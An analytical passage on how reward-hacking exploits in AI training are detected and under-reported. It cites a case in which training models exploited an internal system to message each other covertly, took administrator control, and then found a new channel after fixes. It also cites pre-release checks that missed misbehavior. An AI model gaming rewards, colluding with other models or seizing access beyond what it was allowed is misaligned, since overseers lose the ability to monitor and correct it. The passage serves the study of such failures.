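Developers have reason to report an exploit that raised a score or embarrassed them, but little reason to report one that never spread. The agent Xiaomi used to search for exploits found many that the company had not seen its models use in training. Zarov and colleagues calculated that, in an environment based on cryptographic tests, a program that guessed at random would have scored about eight times as much as their partial reference solution, but they report no model that used this exploit. An exploit can evidently be available and offer a high reward without anyone noticing a takeover. Estimating how often rare exploits spread would require a count of all such exploits, including those that no model ever used, and no developer publishes one.

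There is also a bias in the other direction, because some takeovers go unnoticed. Rogero describes a case in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It closed the holes and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero presents this as a case of training reinforcing the hacking. That is plausible, but his account doesn't establish that the runs that used the system earned more reward. Anthropic also acknowledges, in its assessment of its own models' security incidents, that its pre-release checks did not warn it of such severe misbehavior.

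A rising score is also an unreliable sign of an exploit, because real improvement raises it too. In Qwen's run with the blocker in place, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130 over training, and the team treats this as a real gain in the model's ability to work on long tasks. Anyone who saw only the score could confuse such a gain with an exploit. Testing the same checkpoint once with the loophole open and once with it closed would distinguish them.
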